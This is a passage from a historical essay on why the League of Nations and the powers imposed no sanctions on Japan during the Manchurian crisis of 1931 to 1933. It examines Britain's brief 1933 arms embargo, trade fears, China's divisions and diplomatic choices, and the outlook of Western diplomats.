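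Lynskey favoured a boycott that included the League, the United States and the Soviet Union and cut off everything except possibly food. She expected some smuggling but thought that closing the world's ports would stop enough trade to be effective without a blockade. She expected a refusal of financial dealings to work even faster. She thought a joint threat in the first weeks, followed by a boycott, could have stopped Japan. By 1934 she thought an embargo on military supplies alone would be too little. She did not estimate how many months a full boycott would take to work.

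Lynskey also reported the objection that a boycott would hurt the United States most, ruin silk workers and cotton planters, and deepen the depression. She answered that a future war in the Far East would hurt Americans more. But planters with unsold cotton were certain to lose sales under a boycott, while the war might never happen.

### Britain's arms embargo of 1933

Britain tried one material measure, which lasted two weeks. On 27 February 1933, three days after the Assembly adopted its report, the Labour leader George Lansbury asked the government to stop arms exports to Japan alone and cut off Japan's credit. He believed that no government could carry on a war without arms and credit (Hansard, 1933). Another member asked whether he would send the British fleet to stop American arms from reaching Japan. Lansbury replied that the Americans would do what they thought right.

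Simon then announced a narrower measure. From that day the government would license no arms exports to Japan or China. Existing contracts would stand, because cancelling them might bring demands for compensation. He called the embargo provisional. The government had asked about half a dozen of the main arms-producing countries whether they would agree to joint controls, and none had yet given a final answer. He conceded that other suppliers could still sell to the Far East.

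He included China because he feared an incident at sea. If Britain armed one side and refused the other, he said, a cargo for "X" might meet the forces of "Y" in the China Seas, where only "Y" had any power. He plainly meant that the Japanese navy might stop a British ship bound for China. "I do not intend my own country to get into trouble about it," he told the House.

An embargo on both sides was bound to hurt China more, because Japan had a large arms industry and China did not. In the first twenty-seven days of February, the British government had licensed more than six million rifle cartridges for China and none for Japan, according to Hansard (1933). The embargo stopped new orders of this kind. The Spectator's *Parliament* (1933) rejected Simon's argument that an impartial Lytton report required an impartial policy. It said the Commons had received Simon's speech fairly well mainly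 because he promised that Britain would not be dragged into war.

The controls also had gaps. They applied only to goods leaving British ports, so British-owned factories abroad could still sell to either side, as ministers confirmed on 6 March (Hansard, 1933). Baldwin said three days later (Hansard, 1933) that the embargo did not affect aircraft manufacture in Japan, which British licences of the previous year had allowed.

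No other government followed. Simon said that, as far as he knew, no other country required a licence for arms exports. France and Czechoslovakia had just voted for the Assembly's report, and one member asked Simon whether he had noticed how busy their arms works, Creusot and Škoda, had become.

Baldwin lifted the embargo on 13 March. He said that MacDonald and Simon had talked to other governments at Geneva and found no prospect of an agreement, and that an embargo that Britain alone observed served no purpose. Two days later he said that the government had not specifically sought an embargo on Japan alone or on both Japan and China, only a policy that the world would accept (Hansard, 1933). When the embargo ended, the Board of Trade had a pending application to send 150 machine-guns to Japan. On 24 March it issued a licence for 150 guns of the same calibre, according to Hansard's *Arms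 (Export Licences)* (1933).

The episode is the best direct evidence that governments would not give up trade unless others did too. The orders at stake were small, and Britain had better means of stopping them than any other supplier, yet it ended its embargo after fourteen days when others kept selling. Even here, fear of a clash with Japan mattered as much as trade, since it led Simon to rule out an embargo on Japan alone before he knew what other governments would do.

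The League's advisory committee discussed arms exports for some months. In June, a member of Parliament asked whether the committee had considered a general ban on imports from Japan, and Eden replied that it had not (Hansard, 1933).

### Did governments fear losing trade?

Some British firms would have gained from a wider embargo. Lancashire's cotton mills were losing overseas markets to cheap Japanese cloth. The speaker who followed Simon on 27 February, apparently the Liberal leader Sir Herbert Samuel, told the Commons that an embargo on trade with Japan would benefit British trade "in many particulars". He wanted members to ignore this and judge the measure on its merits.

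Japan took well under 5% of Britain's exports, so the direct loss to Britain as a whole would have been modest. The empire would have been hit harder, because Japan bought a large share of India's raw cotton exports and was one of Australia's most important wool customers. This may explain the warning in the March 1932 sanctions paper about strained relations with India and Australia.

In the British papers that historians have quoted most often, lost trade is a much less prominent objection to sanctions than the fear of Japanese retaliation or the belief that sanctions would fail. Counting the objections across all the cabinet and Foreign Office files might change this ranking somewhat.

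The advisory committee's secret paper on sanctions mentioned lost business plainly, so officials evidently felt no need to hide the point from one another. This makes it less likely that ministers talked about war to cover a commercial motive.

British officials had raised this objection before the slump. According to Babij, they warned in a 1923 report that economic warfare could lose Britain overseas markets and drive financial business out of London. He thinks such warnings carried more weight with politicians when unemployment was high. Sanctions on Germany would have endangered British banks more than sanctions on Japan. In 1933 the committee warned that if Germany responded to sanctions by refusing to repay its short-term British loans, London would face a first-class financial crisis. Babij reports no such warning about Japan.

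American opponents of sanctions also talked mainly about war. When Newton Baker and his fellow petitioners asked for American support for a boycott, Senator Borah replied that it would be the best way to bring about a war with Japan, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Foreigners in Shanghai* (1932). The report mentions no appeal from him to silk workers and cotton farmers, who had votes and were already suffering. Bunk's *Do Sanctions Work?* says that some 52 countries accepted a loss of trade to impose sanctions on Italy in 1935, when the slump was not yet over.

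### Japan's own weakness in the slump

The Depression also hurt Japan. Many farming families raised silkworms for cash, and falling silk prices ruined them. Japan had returned to the gold standard in January 1930, at a rate that made its exports expensive. When Britain left gold, speculators bet that Japan would have to do the same, and Japan spent much of its gold defending the yen before abandoning the gold standard in December 1931. A joint embargo in autumn 1931, or even a refusal of trade credit by London and New York, would have come when Japan's reserves were shrinking and the price of silk, its main export, had already fallen.

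Officials in Tokyo took the threat of a boycott seriously. In February 1932 a Foreign Office spokesman, whom Lynskey quotes from the *New York Times*, called an economic boycott "tantamount to war" and said Japan could hardly imagine the effects of a conflict with the whole world. He was trying to deter a boycott, so he had reason to stress both the harm to Japan and the risk of war. His words support Salter's view that Japan was unusually exposed, but they also support the British officials who expected it to fight. Japan did so in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil.

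The slump also made sanctions easier to evade. Exporters everywhere had unsold cotton, oil and metals, so Japan would have found willing suppliers wherever a government failed to police its ports. A ban on new loans would have had little effect, because foreign lending had almost stopped. Hard times at home also made Manchuria, with its coal, soya beans and railways, look more valuable to the Japanese public.

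Japan's economy was weak only briefly. After the country left the gold standard, the yen lost more than half its value against the dollar within about a year, and Japanese cotton cloth became much cheaper abroad. Exports recovered strongly in 1932, although the army was spending heavily in Manchuria. When the Assembly condemned Japan in February 1933, the Japanese economy was growing again, while American banks were failing and British unemployment was close to its peak.

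## Chinese weakness and China's own choices

Two explanations for the lack of sanctions concern China. The first is that the country was too divided to fight, so an embargo would have had no Chinese army in the field to support. Sanctions take months to work, and an occupying army that meets no resistance can consolidate its hold in that time. The second is that China's government chose not to demand sanctions, and other governments saw no reason to take risks that China had not asked them to take.

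### A divided country

In 1931 the national government at Nanking controlled only part of China. Chiang Kai-shek had defeated a coalition of northern generals the year before. He spent the summer of 1931 in Kiangsi, in the south-east, on his third campaign against the Communists, who governed large rural areas there and proclaimed a Chinese Soviet Republic in November. He had also detained Hu Han-min, a senior leader of the ruling party, the Kuomintang. In protest, Hu's supporters and several southern generals set up a rival national government at Canton, with Eugene Chen as foreign minister. On 15 September, three days before the explosion at Mukden, the American consul general at Nanking relayed unofficial information that the Japanese military was helping the Canton faction, according to the US State Department.

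The Yangtze and Huai rivers flooded that summer, affecting at least 25 million people. In September the government was arranging to buy American wheat on credit to feed the refugees.

On paper, China had the largest army in the world, with 1.5 million soldiers, but the government struggled to pay them. Half of them were there to watch the other half, according to *Foreign Commentary Changes Nothing* (2021), a transcript from the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century.

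The Lytton commissioners described this disorder at length. They wrote that the Communists had become a rival to the national government, with their own army, laws and territory. They thought that China's civil wars and weak central government had harmed every country that dealt with it, Japan most of all. But they thought China had made considerable progress since 1922, when rival governments in Peking and Canton had each claimed to rule the country, and they did not think the disorder justified the Kwantung Army's actions.

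### Non-resistance

Manchuria fell quickly even though the Kwantung Army had only about 10,000 men there in September 1931, and Japan's own ambassador in London said on 22 September that the Chinese forces were superior. Marshal Chang Hsueh-liang, who ruled Manchuria, was in Peking, and many of his best troops were also south of the Great Wall, where he had taken them in 1930 to support Chiang.

A Chinese-language thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan describes the first night from the Chinese side. When Japanese troops attacked the North Barracks at Mukden, Chang's chief of staff telephoned him for orders. Chang told him to avoid a clash and not to retaliate with force, because retaliation might turn the incident into open hostilities. The brigade in the barracks withdrew, except for one regiment, which fought briefly on its way out. A Chinese adviser told the Japanese consulate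 that China would not resist and asked it to stop the shelling. The consulate replied that diplomats could not directly stop a military operation.

According to a passage of the Lytton report on ibiblio, the Chinese told the commissioners that Chang had ordered special care before that night to avoid clashes with the Japanese, and that the sentries at the barracks carried dummy rifles. In a dispatch of 20 September, included in *90 years ago today* (2021), the American vice consul at Mukden wrote that the Chinese troops had orders to withdraw at the first sign of trouble and showed little desire to fight.

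Accounts differ on who was responsible for the policy of restraint. The History of the Twentieth Century attributes it to Chiang, while the Taiwanese thesis traces that night's order to Chang, who said late in life that the decision had been his own. Chiang soon made restraint part of a wider policy of relying on the League. Reuters reported from Nanking on 22 September that he would fight if the League failed to uphold justice.

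China's restraint helped its case at Geneva, because Japan could not plausibly describe the occupation as a war that both sides had started. But it let the Kwantung Army take the main cities of southern Manchuria within days, before any embargo could have taken effect.

### Japan's claim that China was not an organised state

The Covenant's preamble mentions dealings between "organised peoples". In February 1932 Japan used this phrase to argue that China, which had no effective central government, could not claim the Covenant's full protection. Japan also wanted to revise the Nine-Power Treaty on the grounds that China could not maintain order, a claim that American officials disputed, according to the Press Association's *The Nine-Power Treaty*. Japan raised China's disorder again in its reply to the Lytton report, the League of Nations' *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report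 of the Commission* (1932).

The argument was legally weak, because the Covenant protected members' territory whether or not they were well governed, and the Assembly had elected China to the Council on 14 September 1931, four days before the explosion. But the argument was politically useful, because Britain, France and the United States themselves kept troops, gunboats and special courts in China on the grounds that Chinese authorities could not protect foreigners.

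Wellington Koo, one of China's leading diplomats, answered Japan at the Council on 21 November 1932. In *A Statement of the Views of the Chinese Government on the Report* (1932), he said that the Japanese delegate's speech made Japan sound like "a meek lamb in the teeth of ferocious China".

### Resistance at Shanghai and in Jehol

The fighting at Shanghai suggested that China could resist. The Nineteenth Route Army, a Cantonese force stationed near the city, fought the Japanese landing force on 28 January 1932 and held its lines in Chapei. In mid-February the government sent two of its own best divisions to help. Japan had to bring in army divisions, and the defenders withdrew only in early March, when Japanese troops landed up the Yangtze behind their lines.

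The Chinese authorities still tried to keep the battle from spreading. On 11 February, two weeks into the fighting, the American consul general, Cunningham, reported that Chapei was relatively quiet apart from occasional gunfire. The mayor's office had just told him that Chinese troops in Nantao, another Chinese district, had strict instructions not to cause trouble (Cunningham, 1932, *The Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham) to the Secretary of State*).

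For about five weeks, then, China had the kind of army that sanctions were thought to require. Its resistance impressed people abroad and helped bring about the peace talks. But the day before Cunningham sent his report, Eden had told the House of Commons that the question of sanctions had not arisen.

Chinese forces resisted much less in Jehol a year later. According to the US State Department, American diplomats thought the Japanese advanced so quickly partly because of a lack of cooperation between the forces of the governor, Tang Yu-lin, and other Chinese troops. The Chinese government ordered Tang's arrest for desertion. In early April, with fighting still going on near the Great Wall, Chiang had to return to Kiangsi because of developments there. The next day China's minister in Washington told the under secretary of state that the Chinese people were demanding a resistance that their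 government could not offer.

The fighting in Jehol is the best evidence that China's weakness discouraged sanctions. By the time the Assembly condemned Japan in February 1933, a government considering an embargo had good reason to doubt that the Chinese army could hold out until the embargo took effect. The fighting in Shanghai is evidence against this explanation, because no government proposed an embargo even at the height of Chinese resistance.

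### The boycott

Chinese merchants, students and Kuomintang branches began a new boycott of Japanese goods in July 1931, after anti-Chinese riots in Korea, and intensified it after the seizure of Mukden. Anti-Japanese societies inspected warehouses, seized stocks and punished merchants who went on trading.

Japan's exports to China, excluding Hong Kong and the leased territory, were worth about 260 million yen in 1930. In 1931 they fell by about two-fifths, while Japan's total exports fell by a little over a fifth. In 1932 Japan's total exports recovered strongly, but its exports to China fell again, to about half their 1930 value. Japan's share of China's imports dropped from about a fifth in 1931 to about a seventh in 1932, though the Chinese figures exaggerate the fall because China's customs service lost control of the ports in Manchuria in 1932. The global slump accounts for some of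 the fall in 1931, but it does not explain why Japan lost so much more in China than elsewhere.

The boycott shows that China, though poor and divided, was willing to bear some of the cost of economic pressure on Japan. China would therefore already have been carrying out a large part of any League embargo. But the boycott did not get Japan to leave Manchuria, and at Shanghai the Japanese navy used it as a pretext to intervene.

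Japan called the Chinese boycott a hostile act directed by the Chinese government. The Lytton commissioners found that the Kuomintang had organised and coordinated the campaign. Koo replied that even if the government was involved, the boycott was "a justifiable pacific and self-denying means of defence", according to an American telegram published by the US State Department. The Assembly's report of February 1933 sided largely with China, treating the boycott after 18 September 1931 as a form of reprisal. In effect, League members accepted that China could restrict its trade with Japan, while they continued to trade with Japan themselves.

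### Why China avoided calling it a war

China's first appeal to the League asked for conciliation under Article 11. The government made the appeal on Koo's advice, according to *The League of Nations starts its conciliation machinery*. As Lauterpacht summarises it, China wanted the Council to restore the pre-invasion territorial position and determine what compensation Japan owed. On 23 September the American consul at Geneva reported that China was reluctant to admit a state of war.

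China had practical reasons for this reluctance. A state of war would have given Japan the right to blockade Chinese ports and stop neutral ships carrying arms. China bought much of its modern weaponry abroad and collected much of its revenue from customs duties at the ports, so a blockade would have hurt it badly. Japan could also have attacked Shanghai and the Yangtze cities with less fear of foreign protests. Chiang was preparing for further campaigns against the Communists and did not want a general war he expected to lose.

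By denying that a state of war existed, China also made it easier for governments that read Article 16 narrowly to say that the article did not apply.

### The plan of 8 January 1932

Chiang resigned in December 1931, partly under pressure from student protests over Manchuria, and in January the Canton leaders joined a new government at Nanking, with Sun Fo as premier and Eugene Chen as foreign minister. Both wanted a more active policy, but they didn't control Chiang's armies or have enough money to pay for such a policy.

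On 8 January Willys Peck, the American consul general at Nanking, delivered Stimson's note on non-recognition to Chen. Peck (1932) reported in *The Consul General at Nanking (Peck) to the Secretary of State* that Chen told him the government had decided to break off relations with Japan and then invoke the economic sanctions in Article 16, both "almost immediately". Chen added that invoking the sanctions would require the Council to meet earlier than planned.

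At four o'clock Chen sent for Peck "in haste" and told him that both steps were on hold. The government had studied the note and wanted to see whether it might achieve the same result. According to Peck, Chen asked whether Washington had the Nine-Power Treaty in mind and whether it would call a conference of the signatories or support a Chinese request for one. Stimson replied that he saw no immediate occasion for a conference and that proposing one would not be opportune.

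Chen and his colleagues suspended China's appeal within three hours, though nobody in Washington had asked them to. They did so because they hoped for American help, which they considered more valuable than anything they could get by invoking Article 16. When Stimson refused a conference, the government no longer had a reason to wait, but it did not revive the plan at once.

### The government changes course

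The ministers were also considering negotiations with Japan. On 5 January Chen and Peck had talked about possibly opening discussions. On 20 January Peck reported that some members of the government wanted to invoke Article 16, request a Nine-Power conference and break off relations, but had made no definite decision. In a telegram that day, the American minister in China described a conversation with Koo about whether China should negotiate directly with Japan. The US State Department's list of papers for 1932 summarizes these telegrams.

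On 25 January the American consul general at Shanghai reported that Chen and Sun Fo had resigned in protest at the government's passive policy. Chiang and Wang Ching-wei, another senior Kuomintang leader, took control and decided to be conciliatory towards Japan's demands at Shanghai. The US State Department's *Index* to its 1932 papers records that Chiang opposed breaking off relations with Japan and other steps leading to war.

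Wang explained the disagreement to Peck two days later. He said Chen had wanted to break off relations to create a situation that would compel foreign powers to intervene. Wang thought this wholly inadequate and argued that Japan's conduct had already given the powers ample grounds. He said China would negotiate if foreign governments helped or sent observers. Peck also saw Chiang, who said very little about his own views but pressed him on what course Washington thought China should take. Peck answered evasively.

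Meanwhile, at Geneva, China's new delegate, W. W. Yen, was considering whether to declare that Japan had violated Article 12 and ask the Council whether Articles 13 and 16 should apply. He was waiting for instructions from Nanking. According to Gilbert, the Chinese delegation felt that relying only on Article 11 had failed, but it feared losing the League's support and wanted to follow American policy as far as possible. Gilbert reported "great apprehension" at Geneva about what might follow if China went ahead, though he warned that governments often stated intentions there as a negotiating tactic.

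China's appeal of 29 January invoked Articles 10 and 15 but not Article 16. The text on ibiblio describes Japanese aggression and, following the wording of Article 15, a dispute "likely to lead to an immediate rupture between China and Japan". To invoke Article 16, China would have had to say that war had already begun.

### Did China ask for sanctions later?

There is no sign that China formally asked for measures under Article 16 later in the dispute. In the Assembly debate of March 1932, Yen said that if mediation failed, his government expected the Assembly to exhaust every provision of Article 15. Neither he nor any other delegate proposed using Article 16. The State Department's index lists China's appeals up to early May 1932 under Articles 10, 11 and 15, and its summaries of papers from mid-January to early April 1933 mention no request for League sanctions. These American records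 may be incomplete, but a formal request would have been a major event, and American diplomats at Geneva were reporting on the League almost daily.

China did ask for narrower measures. In February 1933 a spokesman for its Foreign Office said that an arms embargo should apply only to Japan, the aggressor. On 20 March the Chinese minister in Washington asked the United States to take specific actions against Japan. The Chinese government also pressed the League by hinting in January that China might leave it.

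The Evening Post's *No Hope from League* (1933), quoting the *Manchester Guardian*, reported that the Chinese delegation had by then advised its government that nothing could be expected from the League and that China must defend itself. During the Jehol campaign Koo, in the newspaper article *Against Japan*, called the fighting there war in every sense of the word. But on 1 March China's minister in Washington denied that China had recalled its minister from Tokyo. China therefore kept up diplomatic relations with a state that its own delegate said was waging war on it, which weakened any case for Article 16.

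At the end of March China's foreign minister, Lo Wen-kan, still said he was hopeful that the League would act, according to *Opinion in China*. In September, four months after Chinese officers had signed the Tanggu truce, Koo rebuked the League's members. He asked the Assembly how the Covenant could become a reality in Europe if it was "a scrap of paper east of Suez", as the United Press Association's *The League Covenant* reported.

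### Did Chinese caution cause the powers' inaction?

The order of events suggests that Chinese caution was not the main reason the League imposed no sanctions. The British cabinet had turned away from coercion by mid-November 1931, when it feared that China might invoke Article 16. That month Briand was anxious that China not invoke even Article 15. If the lack of a Chinese appeal had been holding them back, they would not have worried about one. Drummond had also urged the Chinese to be prudent after the October vote. China's diplomats had good reason to think that a request for sanctions would annoy the governments whose help they needed and would probably fail.

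But foreign discouragement does not explain all of China's choices. Chiang would have had reasons to avoid a wider war even if Britain and France had been more willing to act. The resignations of 25 January resulted from a dispute inside the Chinese government, and Chen suspended the plan of 8 January because of hopes that went well beyond anything the Americans had offered.

China's appeals during its next war with Japan give some idea of what an earlier request might have achieved. Full-scale war began in July 1937, and in September China appealed to the League under several articles, including Article 17, which extended the League's procedures to non-members such as Japan and could lead to the use of Article 16. According to an American telegram published by the US State Department, Chinese diplomats said in 1938 that they had held back from pressing for Article 17 to be applied. League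 members had begged China to spare them embarrassment and had promised it individual aid, the diplomats said, but only the Soviet Union had kept its promise. In September 1938 Koo urged the Assembly to apply the article immediately. *The Consul at Geneva (Bucknell) to the Secretary of State* reports that he also asked for an embargo on arms, aircraft, oil, essential raw materials and credit. The Council left each member free to decide whether to apply Article 16 and organised no common embargo.

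The comparison is imperfect, because Europe was close to war over Czechoslovakia that month and governments had even less to spare for East Asia than in 1932. Still, it shows League members urging China not to press its case, then failing to act together once it did. A request in January 1932 would probably have met a similar response, but it would have given supporters of sanctions a definite proposal to campaign for. It would also have forced Britain and France to refuse openly or explain why Article 16 did not apply, a choice they avoided partly because China did not press them.

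Chinese weakness may have mattered more by affecting how foreign governments judged the seizure. Huang Tzu-chin, a historian in Taiwan, argues in a Japanese-language article that the powers did not necessarily regard expansion into another country's territory as a crime, since strong states had often done the same. He says they sympathised with Japan and wanted to stay out of the dispute. If he is right, a formal request from China would not have made them willing to act.

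## The view that the powers did not want to act

Huang's claim that the powers sympathised with Japan is part of a wider argument that the League's leading members could have hurt Japan but saw too little wrong in its actions to want to. Some who take this view point to the imperial interests that Western governments shared with Japan, and others to the outlook of diplomats trained before 1914. Many officials in the autumn of 1931 also held back because they believed that foreign pressure would ruin the civilian ministers in Tokyo who might still restrain the army.

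### Members of the same club

John Gittings, a British journalist who wrote about China, made the imperial argument in a 1973 review, since republished by ChinaFile, of *The Limits of Foreign Policy*, Thorne's book on the crisis. Gittings described China as a "semi-colonial country" and Japan as a member of "the same club" of colonial powers as Britain, France and the United States. By 1931 Japan's business and investment in China matched Britain's. These powers had agreed to the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, which was meant to end the scramble for spheres of influence. Japan broke the treaty in Manchuria, but the others had taken part in the earlier scramble, and Chinese nationalists were attacking their privileges as well as Japan's.

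Western governments therefore readily accepted that the dispute had two sides. Gittings wrote that once they conceded that Japan might have some sort of case, "China's cause was lost", and the enquiry and the attempts at conciliation followed from that concession.

British papers give Gittings some support. On 6 February 1932, in the second week of the fighting at Shanghai, Sir Victor Wellesley, the deputy under-secretary at the Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum on the Far Eastern problem. Thorne records that Vansittart thought it "powerful and reasoned" and, for the most part, an argument on Japan's behalf. On 17 February Simon passed on to the cabinet the advice of British observers in Shanghai. They blamed Japan for the fighting but thought that, now it had begun, a Japanese success would be safer for the International Settlement than a Chinese one. This is the closest the papers come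 to the evidence Gittings needs, because the observers judged a battle on Chinese soil by its effect on foreign privileges there.

Some members of Parliament made the imperial argument openly. In March 1932 one of them asked the Commons not to "segregate Japan from all the other great nations" by demanding that it alone satisfy "a heavenly tribunal" (Hansard, 1932). In the debate of 27 February 1933, Leo Amery, a former colonial secretary, said more bluntly that British policy in India and Egypt would "stand condemned if we condemn Japan". He argued that Japan had spent lives and money to keep Russia out of Manchuria, had made it the most prosperous part of China, and needed markets and order there. He called the Covenant's principle that all states were equal and inviolable "utterly unreal".

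Anti-communism also played a part. When Lansbury told the House that some Japanese wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it grew too dangerous, a couple of members cheered. He said two others had recently told him that a quarrel between Russia and Japan would make it easier to deal with communism in Europe.

But Amery was attacking his own party's government. Simon had just told the House that Japan had "taken the law into her own hands", and three days earlier Britain had voted for the Assembly's report. Samuel also answered the Japanese delegate's taunt that the European powers had themselves scrambled for territory. According to Hansard, he admitted there was substance in it but said the powers had since changed course. Britain had handed the port of Weihaiwei back to China, and he saw no reason why one power should profit from the restraint of the rest.

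Early in February 1933 newspaper correspondents in Geneva reported that Britain had promised Japan support in Manchuria in return for the evacuation of Shanghai. They also reported that the British delegation was trying to remove the passage on non-recognition from the Assembly's draft report. The Foreign Office denied both stories (*Clearing the Air*, Papers Past). An official denial proves little, but the passage stayed in and Britain voted for the report.

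Shared imperial interest explains why British officials gave Japan the benefit of the doubt in Manchuria. It explains less about what they did once Japan threatened Britain's position in China. Imperial powers have reason to restrain one that takes more than its share, and by 1933 Japanese troops were moving towards Peking and Tientsin, where Britain had interests.

### Diplomats trained before 1914

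In *Railways and Diplomats*, the historian Miklós Lojkó considers American absence, the Depression and the League's own defects necessary but not sufficient to explain the lack of sanctions. He argues that the Covenant's moral code conflicted with that of the men who had to apply it. The Covenant treated the seizure of a neighbour's territory as a wrong against every member, but these men had grown up when great powers routinely used force in China and then made a new treaty.

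His main evidence comes from the two senior British diplomats in the region. Sir Miles Lampson, the minister in China, wrote in August 1933 that foreign powers had in the past "had occasion to chastise the Chinese" and had then resumed friendly relations, perhaps with more respect on both sides. He thought results might yet justify Japan's policy in Manchuria, and he advised the Chinese government to cut its losses there. Lindley, the ambassador in Tokyo, wrote on the day the Assembly condemned Japan that China's only wise course had been to come to terms quickly. He complained that governments had applied the League's principles "as if they had descended on Geneva directly from Heaven", and added that every well-informed mission in Tokyo agreed with him.

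The officials look less hypocritical in Lojkó's argument than in Gittings's account. A diplomat who thought the dispute should end in a bargain between the stronger and the weaker party could work hard for conciliation and sincerely believe that sanctions would wreck it. Lojkó concludes that neither Britain nor France was "at heart convinced of the rights and wrongs of the case".

But Lindley was writing to complain that he had lost the argument. He blamed himself for having "entirely failed" to make London see the danger of antagonising Japan. A Foreign Office official noted on the dispatch that the atmosphere of Tokyo naturally coloured the ambassador's views, that the danger of a clash had been greatly exaggerated, and that "our plighted word cannot lightly be gone back upon". In May 1933 William Lunn, a Labour member, asked Simon about press reports that Lindley had justified the seizure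 of Manchuria in an interview in Canada. Simon would not comment before seeing Lindley, but said that British policy was loyalty to the Assembly's report (Hansard, 1933). Lampson was not consistent either, warning in February 1933 that if Britain seemed to condone injustice or shield Japan, the effects might be "deplorable and world-wide".

Opinions did not divide by generation either. Cecil, the best-known British champion of the Covenant, was born in 1864, eight years before Lindley. Eden, who answered for the Foreign Office when MPs asked about sanctions, was born in 1897 and had fought in the First World War, which was supposed to have discredited the old diplomacy.

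Lord Lytton fits Lojkó's argument even less well. He did as much as anyone to establish that Japan was in the wrong, and he was a leading member of the League of Nations Union, the main British campaign for the League. Yet he strongly opposed economic sanctions, because he believed that if the world disgraced Japan and then left it alone, Japanese opinion would turn against the militarists. Lojkó thinks that Lytton, too, was judging events by the assumptions of another age. But a believer in the Covenant and a sceptic like Lindley both rejected sanctions, so the clash between their outlooks cannot explain why sanctions were ruled out.

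The United States raises a similar difficulty. Lojkó thinks the country could condemn Japan without inconsistency because it had not been one of the original coercive powers in China. Its government still refused to impose sanctions. Some prominent Americans also made the kind of excuse for Japan that Lojkó finds in British dispatches. Admiral Montgomery Taylor, who commanded the American fleet in Asian waters, compared Japan's position in Manchuria to that of the United States in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine.

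### Shidehara and the moderates in Tokyo

The third reason for holding back, which even governments with no sympathy for the seizure could share, was that restraint might help Japan's civilian ministers control the army. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, had become known in the 1920s for cooperating with the Western powers and avoiding force in China. Foreign threats could allow the army to present itself as the nation's defender and the ministers as tools of foreigners, while more time might allow the cabinet to regain control. Stimson wrote in his diary that he wanted the Japanese to know he was watching them, but in a way that would help Shidehara, who was "on the right side".

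Stimson distinguished between the Japanese government and its army in his first message to Tokyo. In the State Department's *Memorandum Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Debuchi)* (1931), dated 22 September, he pointed out that the army had taken most of its actions before the news reached Tokyo. He opposed a commission of enquiry the next day for the same reason.

There was good evidence for this view. The American chargé in Tokyo reported on 28 September that Shidehara had been "in dread of such an incident", and that he himself did not believe the foreign ministry approved of using force (State Department). The Japanese government disavowed the army's appointment of a Japanese mayor at Mukden. Its ambassador in Washington, Debuchi Katsuji, told Castle that civilians were now largely in control. American observers reported that Japanese soldiers had left Tunhua,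 a town east of Kirin, on 5 October. Even the *Manchester Guardian*, a newspaper friendly to the League, urged circumspection on 30 September because of the "uncertainty as to whether the soldiers or politicians really rule Japan". In late November, after American protests, the General Staff in Tokyo ordered back a column advancing on Chinchow.

Some people had read the situation differently from the start. Johnson, the American minister in China, reported on 22 September that he could find no sign of an accident or of action by "minor and irresponsible officials". He thought the operation "must fall within any definition of war", according to RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2019). T. V. Soong, China's finance minister, told the Americans on 7 October that the military controlled Japan and that Japan would not oppose a firm American attitude. The State Department itself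 had told Drummond on 22 September that the advance looked carefully prepared. Stimson could agree with Johnson and Soong about the army because he was betting that the cabinet would undo what the army had planned.

The cabinet instead went along with the army. On 22 September it agreed to pay for troops who had crossed into Manchuria from Korea without orders. On 12 October it told the Council's members that China must settle certain fundamental points before Japan withdrew, so Shidehara was now bargaining with territory the army had taken. When Stimson asked him about the bombing of Chinchow, he merely forwarded the military's account. His government resigned in December, and the army took Chinchow three weeks after the new government came in. In May 1932 naval officers murdered the new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and no party leader headed a Japanese government again until after the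 Second World War.

Stimson and the ambassadors mistook a dispute over the army's discipline for a dispute over Japan's aims. Shidehara and his colleagues resented the army's disobedience and would probably have settled for much less than Manchukuo, but they also wanted to secure Japan's position in Manchuria. The public was enthusiastic about the victories, and a minister who ordered a full retreat risked his office and possibly his life. Robert Scalapino, an American political scientist whom Thorne quotes, wrote of Japan after 1931 that it "did not require a fundamental revolution to push the democratic movement aside".

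Patience failed, but that does not show that threats would have worked. An embargo in October 1931 might have split the cabinet from the army, or it might have brought the cabinet down two months sooner. Faith in Shidehara cannot explain why the League imposed no sanctions after he left office in December 1931. A vaguer hope replaced that faith, and in February 1933 Samuel still thought that economic strain and world opinion might soon bring Japan to "a more reasonable state of mind".

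### France and the smaller states

French policy was close to British policy, though France said less in public. In late September 1931, a French diplomat in Washington told the State Department that his government agreed with the American approach. According to the State Department, the French ambassador said on 12 October that Japan had gone too far but had endured much in Manchuria. France also had Indochina to consider, and an item in The Spectator (1932) mentioned "her anxiety" over the colony. Much of the right-wing press in Paris saw Japan as a wartime ally keeping order in a chaotic China.

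France also had a strong reason to want sanctions to succeed somewhere, because it counted on the League to restrain Germany. On 5 February 1932, while Japanese aircraft were bombing Chapei, the French delegation at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva proposed an international force under the League's command. It did not suggest using such a force, or any other penalty, against Japan. French ministers wanted strong sanctions to exist but did not want to use them over Manchuria. They may have feared that a failed embargo in Asia would discredit the sanctions they hoped to use in Europe. Even so, this was a judgment about how much China mattered to them, and neither the Covenant nor the naval balance forced them to make it.

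The smaller states spoke much more firmly. On 26 September 1931, Gilbert reported from Geneva that they saw the dispute as a test case and expected that failure would discredit any later plan for security or disarmament. In December 1932 Czechoslovakia, the Irish Free State, Spain and Sweden asked the Assembly to declare that Japan's operations were not self-defence and that recognising Manchukuo would be incompatible with members' obligations. Japan's delegate, Matsuoka Yōsuke, protested, and the Assembly passed their draft resolution to the Committee of Nineteen without voting on it.

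Simon spoke in the same debate and dwelt on China's faults. A Labour member later told the Commons that the Japanese delegate had been delighted, and had said that Simon put Japan's case more completely in three-quarters of an hour than the delegate had in eight days. Simon's defence was that the Lytton report was balanced and that he had got into "terrible hot water" for saying so.

The four states' draft contained no penalties, however. Countries with no colonies in East Asia and no fleet to send there risked little by speaking firmly. Amery mocked such speeches in February 1933. The Venezuelan delegate had opened the Assembly's debate, he said, and was naturally glad that Britain should throw itself into the breach, while the Lithuanian had devoted a long speech to Vilna, a city that Poland had seized from Lithuania. He was unkind, but the smaller states did have a direct interest in a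 rule against conquest and expected larger ones to enforce it. The historian Eldrid Mageli has found that Norway's foreign ministry was more favourable to Japan than its speeches at Geneva suggested, though this does not show that the other small states were also insincere.

Britain's self-governing dominions were League members in their own right, and they influenced London against sanctions. J. H. Thomas, the dominions secretary, told the cabinet in February 1932 that Article 16 should be abolished. He based this on dominion opinion and his years as a trade union leader, which had convinced him that conciliation worked better than penalties. His objection would have applied to sanctions against any country.

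### Unwilling or unable

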